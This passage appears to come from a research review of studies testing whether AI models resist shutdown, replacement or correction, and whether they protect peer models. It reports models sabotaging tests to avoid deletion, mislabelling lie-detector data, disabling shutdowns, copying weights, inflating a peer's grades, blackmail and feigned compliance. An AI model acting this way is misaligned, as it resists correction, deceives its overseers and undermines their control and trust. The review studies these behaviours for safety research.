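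Researchers could test this by letting neutral agents create successors over many generations, some as exact copies, some through retraining and some from ready-made models. Each successor would get what it believed was a real chance to avoid shutdown by doing its work slightly less well. Thornley's design would look much more durable if successors kept accepting shutdown even when resisters did slightly better work. If they accepted it only while researchers kept removing resisters, people would have to continue removing them for as long as the lineage lasted.

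## What tests of current AI models show

Agents that are fully neutral about shutdown still exist mostly as designs. Today's AI models were trained in other ways, and researchers have tested how they behave when doing their work would lead to their own shutdown or replacement. A model that resists might be protecting itself, its task or its kind. If it is protecting its kind, it should accept replacement by a related model more readily than by an unrelated one that would do the work equally well.

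### Decisions an agent makes about itself

*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from six developers in 142 scenarios in which a person leaves an AI agent to make a decision about itself. In one, a hospital pharmacy's agent finds that its own dose checks are faulty. It ought to file a safety report, but filing one will get it removed.

Another language model plays the person, who describes the problem, hands over the decision and then stays silent. The agent acts through simulated tools. A judge, also a language model, rates the agent from 0 to 3, where 0 means it promptly does what the person needs and 3 means it refuses or defeats the request. Any score above 0 counts as self-preservation. Fixed rules then determine from the record of the agent's actions whether the required step happened.

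The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes. In 70 per cent of those, or about 18 per cent of all episodes, the required step never happened. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, and its older Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 64 per cent. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates. Every agent had a job, so having a goal can't be the only thing that determines whether a model resists.

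These rates don't measure how often agents resist in everyday use, because the basic scenarios put them under strong pressure. In a typical one, removal is permanent, no backup exists, nobody will review what the agent did, and the work has only about a 30 per cent chance of getting done without the agent. The definition is also broad. In 43 per cent of its cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person. The researchers count this as delay because the person had delegated the decision, but accept that deferring to a person can be reasonable.

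For 12 of the scenarios, the researchers eased one pressure at a time and left the others in place. The table's first row gives percentages of all episodes, and the other rows give changes in percentage points.

| What the researchers changed | Agent resisted and the step never happened | Agent resisted, citing its own fate | Agent resisted, citing its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% | 10% | 12% |
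| The agent faces restriction instead of deletion | −12 | −7 | 0 |
| Others can cover the work | −8 | 0 | −6 |
| The person asks for the first steps one by one | −7 | 0 | −6 |
| The person puts people at risk first | −7 | +1 | −6 |
| A better successor is available | −5 | −1 | −3 |

Lowering the stakes reduced resistance the most, but only in cases where agents cited their own fate. Making sure that others could cover the work halved the cases where agents cited the task, and did not affect those where they cited their own fate. There therefore seem to be two kinds of resistance with different causes. Resistance that cites the task roughly fits the argument from usefulness, which implies that shutdown matters less when someone else will carry on the work.

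The bottom row fits less well, because an agent that cares only about the work should welcome a better successor, yet the drop in blocked steps was small enough to be due to chance. However, the work in those scenarios still had only a 30 per cent chance of getting done without the agent, so the agents had mixed information about what would follow their removal.

An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, so Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of scenarios that present the same decision but vary whether it affects the agent itself. In one pair, an agent takes a knowledge test. When a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in 24 per cent of episodes, compared with 5 per cent when the score changed nothing. In another, an agent labels transcripts that will train a lie detector. Agents mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21 per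 cent of episodes when the detector would monitor them, and in 7 per cent when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. Both results look like self-protection, and the second gives no sign that the agents were equally concerned for other AI.

Two further pairs of tests suggest that agents may resist for reasons other than self-preservation. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 per cent of episodes, but in 54 per cent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. When a budget cut threatened either the agent or an ordinary software tool, agents protected the tool at least as often as themselves (64 per cent of the time against 51). Protecting the tool doesn't show a survival instinct, but we might easily have thought the same behaviour did if the agent had been the one under threat.

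Much of the resistance was also passive. In 35 per cent of cases, the agent promised to take the required step but never did. Some of these agents may have lost track of the job, and the researchers acknowledge that limited ability explains some of what looks like self-preservation. When the shutdown was scheduled to go ahead unless the agent interfered, agents objected slightly more often. But they stopped it in fewer than half of the cases in which they resisted, compared with 82 per cent when they had to carry out the step themselves.

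### Judging the same upgrade from both sides

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for self-preservation without relying on what models say about survival. They made up 1,000 cases in which a company could replace one AI system with another that scored up to 5 percentage points better on average. A model judged each case twice with the same scores, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted a self-preserving reversal when the model recommended keeping the old system in the first role but installing the new one in the second.

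Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 per cent of cases. The rates ran from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of xAI's Grok 4. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would do this 25 per cent of the time, but it would also make the opposite reversal just as often, and that was extremely rare in the tests. Models brought up switching costs and integration risks when they were the system in use, but dismissed the same costs when they were the candidate.

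One innocent explanation is that the models were playing a part and arguing for the side they were assigned. To check which role distorted their judgement, the researchers asked the models to compare the two systems as outsiders. The models' answers as the candidate mostly matched their answers as outsiders, but in the models with the highest rates, their answers as the system in use did not. This suggests something more than equal advocacy for both sides, though people also tend to argue harder when defending their jobs than when applying for them, and a model could have learned that from text.

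The test also gives some evidence about lineage. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B made self-preserving reversals in 77 per cent of cases when the researchers added no description of the new system. The rate fell to 68 per cent when they described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one, and rose to 81 per cent when they mentioned a competitor. For a version trained to reason at length, the fine-tuning description lowered the rate from 33 to 17 per cent, but the rate varied so much between runs that this drop is hard to trust.

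In another experiment, the models judged real products identified by name. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed its replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89 per cent of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent, although both replacements had better scores. GPT-5.1 similarly preferred GPT-5.2 to outside challengers. This is the most direct evidence that a model may favour its own line, but there are two other possible explanations. Upgrading within one company's products is often easier, and the models gave "ecosystem compatibility" as a reason. A model may also have learned from its training text which product is supposed to follow which. Migliarini and colleagues say their data can't separate this kind of knowledge from deliberate tuning.

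Claude Sonnet 4.5 erred in the opposite direction, accepting replacement by nearly any challenger, including some with worse scores. A model that always accepts replacement would get a perfect score on the role-swap test without using the evidence.

### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

In an experiment that Thorstad describes, Schlatter and colleagues tested whether models would resist shutdown, which goes further than recommending against an upgrade. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

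Schlatter and colleagues had instructed the models to solve the problems, without indicating that allowing shutdown was more important. When they told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind then clarified the instructions further. Three leading models stopped resisting altogether when told how to comply. They also stopped when told that they were being shut down to be deleted and replaced by a more capable system. This explanation should have made a model that feared deletion resist more, but it gave a model that wanted the problems solved less reason to resist, since a better system was taking over.

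An agent may also ignore a request to stop because it doubts where the request came from. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore let agents check whether a request carried a trusted operator's signature. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents working on software and observed what each of seven models did next. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of coding tasks, 3.6 per cent on another, and 1.4 per cent in recordings of developers' real work.

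Models ignored many more requests to stop when they couldn't verify them. On the second set of tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B ignored 11.7 per cent of requests when it could verify them and 47.5 per cent when it couldn't. For Anthropic's Fable 5, the figures were 0 and 23 per cent. But a model that obeys any message telling it to stop is easy to sabotage. When the researchers hid fake requests in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32 and Qwen obeyed none. Some apparent resistance is therefore sensible suspicion. In the tests with signatures, suspicion was the most common reason models gave for ignoring requests on the second set of tasks.

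Suspicion that the request was fake can't explain all the failures, because in the recordings of real work about 61 per cent of them came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. In those cases, the models' most common stated reason was that the task came first. One agent put off stopping because its finished repair was still "unsubmitted". Models complied most readily when told that the team had cancelled the task, which is what we would expect if they were protecting their work. But that message didn't order them to shut down, so it may just have been easier to obey.

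Gemini 3.1 Pro's results differed sharply between two tests. It had the highest rate of self-preservation in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, at 64 per cent, but ignored at most 1.1 per cent of the verifiable requests to stop in Biyani and colleagues' test. In the scenarios, it was told that it faced deletion, that nobody was watching and that the decision was its own, whereas in the other test it was ordered to stop. An agent that obeys a direct order may still behave differently when it has discretion. Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent could get a perfect score on their test by persuading its operator never to make the request.

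### Why the studies disagree about threats

Hopman and colleagues looked for scheming, which means pursuing a goal covertly against the operators' wishes. According to a summary by Elstner, one of the researchers, they gave agents opportunities to preserve themselves, gain resources or protect their goals in four realistic settings. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview schemed, 3 per cent of the time in one setting. The researchers could produce high rates of scheming by adding text written to induce it, which encouraged the agent to act independently and pursue its goals. Similar text from commercial products rarely had this effect.

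Google DeepMind got a similar result in its own research code. Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, found that Gemini models didn't scheme without prompting, but sometimes did if the prompt encouraged independence or gave them a hidden goal.

It is less clear whether a threat to an agent's existence matters. In Schlatter and colleagues' experiment, models that already resisted did so modestly more when told that they would never run again. In Hopman and colleagues' study, one model under one modified prompt almost stopped scheming when the threat of deletion was removed. But a notice of permanent termination had no clear effect in *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tested when agents would break a rule to take a useful shortcut. Making the shortcut more useful to the task had a larger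 effect than raising the stakes or mentioning the agent's existence.

These results can all be right, because the researchers measured different things. A shortcut that finishes a task faster doesn't save an agent from deletion, so an agent that feared deletion would have no special reason to take it. Mislabelling transcripts or giving wrong answers in a test might save it, and Zhang and colleagues found an effect there. The models also differ. When restriction replaced deletion, the share of episodes in which Claude Haiku 5.5 blocked the required step fell by 39 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour barely changed.

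Even if deletion has a real effect, the agent may be protecting its work rather than itself. An agent can still do some of its work under restriction but none after deletion, so one that cared only about its work would also mind deletion more. The pairs of scenarios keep the task the same, so they are stronger evidence that an agent is concerned about itself than the effect of lower stakes alone.

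### Protecting other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models protect their kind, which tests of self-preservation can't show. The researchers placed a model in a fictional company and gave it a routine job involving a second AI agent, the peer. For example, the model might have to grade the peer's answers, and a company document would mention that agents below a certain score get shut down. The peer's true score was below that cutoff. Nobody asked the model to protect the peer.

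All eight models the researchers named, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers, sometimes protected another model that faced shutdown. They raised its marks, disabled the shutdown or copied its weights to another server. To check whether the inflated marks reflected protection or careless marking, the researchers compared them with the marks the model gave when no document mentioned shutdown.

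Kahn (2026) reports some of the highest figures in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a friendly peer in 99.7 per cent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly instead, refusing the task and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal.

The researchers also varied how the peer had behaved. The model read a record of 47 rounds of games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, that it had supposedly played with the peer. A cooperative peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a mixed one 5.2 and an uncooperative one 2.1. Models protected all three kinds, but they protected cooperative peers more.

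This pattern fits reciprocity better than kinship, because protection varied with the peer's past behaviour while relatedness stayed the same. By default, the peer belonged to the same model family, so a Gemini model dealt with another Gemini model whichever record it read. Under Hamilton's rule, a clone can be worth helping even if it has been a poor partner. Models might have protected uncooperative peers for this reason, or because they tended to avoid causing any shutdown.

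Testing whether models favor their kin requires varying how related the peer is. The supplement to a follow-up study, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes a comparison that paired two Gemini models and Claude Haiku 4.5 with four kinds of peer: one from the model's own family, one from another company's closed model, one from an open model and a made-up model called Alpha. If models protect peers out of loyalty to kin, they should protect the peer from their own family more than the other three. The supplement doesn't report the results. The design also changes only the peer's name, so it tests how a model treats a peer it believes is related to it.

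Other comparisons in the follow-up test different explanations. In one, the researchers replaced the peer's weights with a customer database to test whether models simply avoid deleting valuable files. They said in both versions that the company no longer needed the files. In another, there was room to save either the peer's weights or a human partner's files, but not both, and the two partners had equally good records. The researchers also removed a passage from the original instructions that told models to plan carefully and complete the task without asking permission. That passage matters because Hopman and colleagues found that encouraging independence could produce scheming.

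*Peer preservation in LLMs a replication and deep dive*, an independent replication, confirmed that five of the original models protect peers, and protect cooperative ones more, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI peer with someone even less like kin than another company's model, a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models in this test, protection of humans and AI did not differ significantly.

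That counts heavily against a lineage explanation of these results, because a human employee shares none of a model's weights and wasn't made by its developer. Hanson might count humans and AIs as kin, but then almost everyone a model could meet would be kin, and the explanation would no longer predict whom the model protects. The simplest reading is that models have a habit of sparing anyone they have worked with and extend it to AI colleagues. This habit is still a fault in a model whose job is to grade others honestly.

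Models also resisted their own shutdown more often when they knew of a peer. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials when it knew of a peer and in 1 per cent when it didn't. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports the same effect in a separate experiment, where resistance rose from 1 to 43 per cent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The argument from usefulness doesn't obviously predict this, since a peer that could take over the work should make a model more willing to stop. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner". Such a model may be preserving itself for its peer's sake, or imitating stories about friends.

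### Weighing the explanations

Much of this behavior can be explained by its usefulness to a task. Agents resist less when others can cover their work, delay stopping so they can submit finished repairs, and break rules more readily when doing so helps. Kahn writes that, according to Google DeepMind research from March 2026, earlier cases of models using blackmail to avoid shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. Without such language, the risk fell to almost nothing. But usefulness doesn't explain why agents would deliberately fail a knowledge test to avoid deletion, unless they expected to do more good afterwards. It also doesn't easily explain why agents protected their peers, since this interfered with the assigned task.

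Unclear instructions explain most of what Schlatter and colleagues first found, and part of what Biyani and colleagues found before they let agents verify requests. They explain less of the results in other studies. One version of Qwen3-30B still made self-preserving reversals in 32 per cent of cases when Migliarini and colleagues told it to accept replacement. In the replication of the peer study, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 identified the conflict with its instructions in its written reasoning, and gave a justification, in 99 per cent of the transcripts where it misbehaved, so misunderstanding doesn't explain its behaviour in those transcripts.

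Models may also be imitating the people in their training text, as Drexler suggests, or the fictional machines that resist shutdown. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) shows that a small amount of the right text can produce the behaviour. The researchers trained models on short answers that argued for the model's continued operation, for instance because shutdown would lose unfinished work and working relationships. When tested in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, the models also argued for their own continuation, most strongly after training on answers that gave the fullest first-person reasons. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training text made other models resist.

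An experiment on rivalry hints at the same cause. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two agents ran short of energy and could share it or attack each other for it. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the prompt called the situation a game. Five other models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared. The figures are consistent with six trials per condition, so GPT-4o may have gone from five attacks to one. But if one word can change a model's behaviour this much, the model is probably responding to the kind of scene the prompt seems to set. The experiment also comes closest here to testing step 6, that agents oppose their rivals, and most of the models did not behave as that step predicts.

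Models that recognise a test might behave better than usual, or they might act out the drama the test seems to invite. The evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the samples where it stated the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated it was a test. In their own study, telling agents they were being evaluated reduced self-preservation only from 68 to 60 per cent. Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 27B wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test in at least 95 per cent of episodes, but still resisted in 29 and 48 per cent respectively.

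Awareness of being tested is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of resistance, but it makes it hard to infer from these rates how often models would resist in real use. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript in the study came from a test. The average for coding benchmarks was about 95 per cent or higher. For real developers' work, it was 43 per cent before the request to stop and 79 per cent with the request included, which suggests that the request itself makes even a realistic setting look like a test.

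The reasoning that models write gives some evidence of why they resist. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of the models in Zhang and colleagues' study, mentioned its own survival in 4 per cent of episodes when the stakes were low and in 45 to 67 per cent otherwise. Its reasoning was mainly about its survival in 35 of the 79 episodes in which it resisted, but it told the person so in only 17 of those 35. Kimi K3 wrote mostly about the people who depended on it, and Qwen 3.8 27B repeatedly mentioned its assigned goal. These three models may well resist for different reasons, in which case no single explanation will cover all AI models.

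None of this evidence fits selection for survival particularly well. In one family of models, the smaller ones protected peers more than the larger ones did, and newer models aren't consistently more self-preserving than older ones. Developers test for this behaviour and train against it, as Boudry and Friederich would expect breeders to do. The tests can't rule out that selection will matter later, because they cover individual models, not populations over many generations.

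### An experiment to separate the explanations

The test proposed earlier, in which the replacement is either a copy of the model or an unrelated model, would distinguish loyalty to a task from loyalty to kin. To test the other explanations, researchers would also need to vary the instructions, the training text and how real the situation seems. In a realistic scenario, an agent might learn halfway through a long coding job that it is due to be replaced, and be able to delay this by doing its work slightly less well.

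| If the agent resists because | The change that should reduce resistance most |
|---|---|
| It wants the task finished | Any replacement that will finish it equally well |
| It favours its own kind | A replacement from its own family, even one with a different job |
| It wants to survive itself | A temporary pause instead of deletion |
| The instructions were unclear | A verified order that puts the replacement ahead of the task |
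| It imitates stories about AI | Training without such stories |
| It is acting out a test | A setting it can't tell apart from real use |

The researchers should test these changes in every combination, because an agent may have more than one reason. Each version should also have a matching one in which an ordinary program or a human colleague faces replacement instead. If the agent protects the program as readily as itself, as agents did in the budget cut, the experiment hasn't found self-preservation.

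Changing the training text is the expensive part because it requires training two models that are alike except that text about machines wanting to live is left out of one model's training data. Researchers could do this with small models first, or further train one of two identical models on such text, as in the study that trained models to produce arguments for their own continuation.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) offer a way to analyse the results. They vary twelve features of an agent's situation, six that should matter to a strategic agent and six that shouldn't, and estimate how much each contributes to unauthorised behaviour. If details with no strategic importance change resistance as much as the prospect of deletion does, the agent probably isn't calculating how to survive.

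Such an experiment would need many trials, because resistance is rare in the most realistic settings. Researchers need about 80 trials in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the resistance rate from 40 to 20 per cent, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They need about 750 in each condition to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 6 to 3 per cent.
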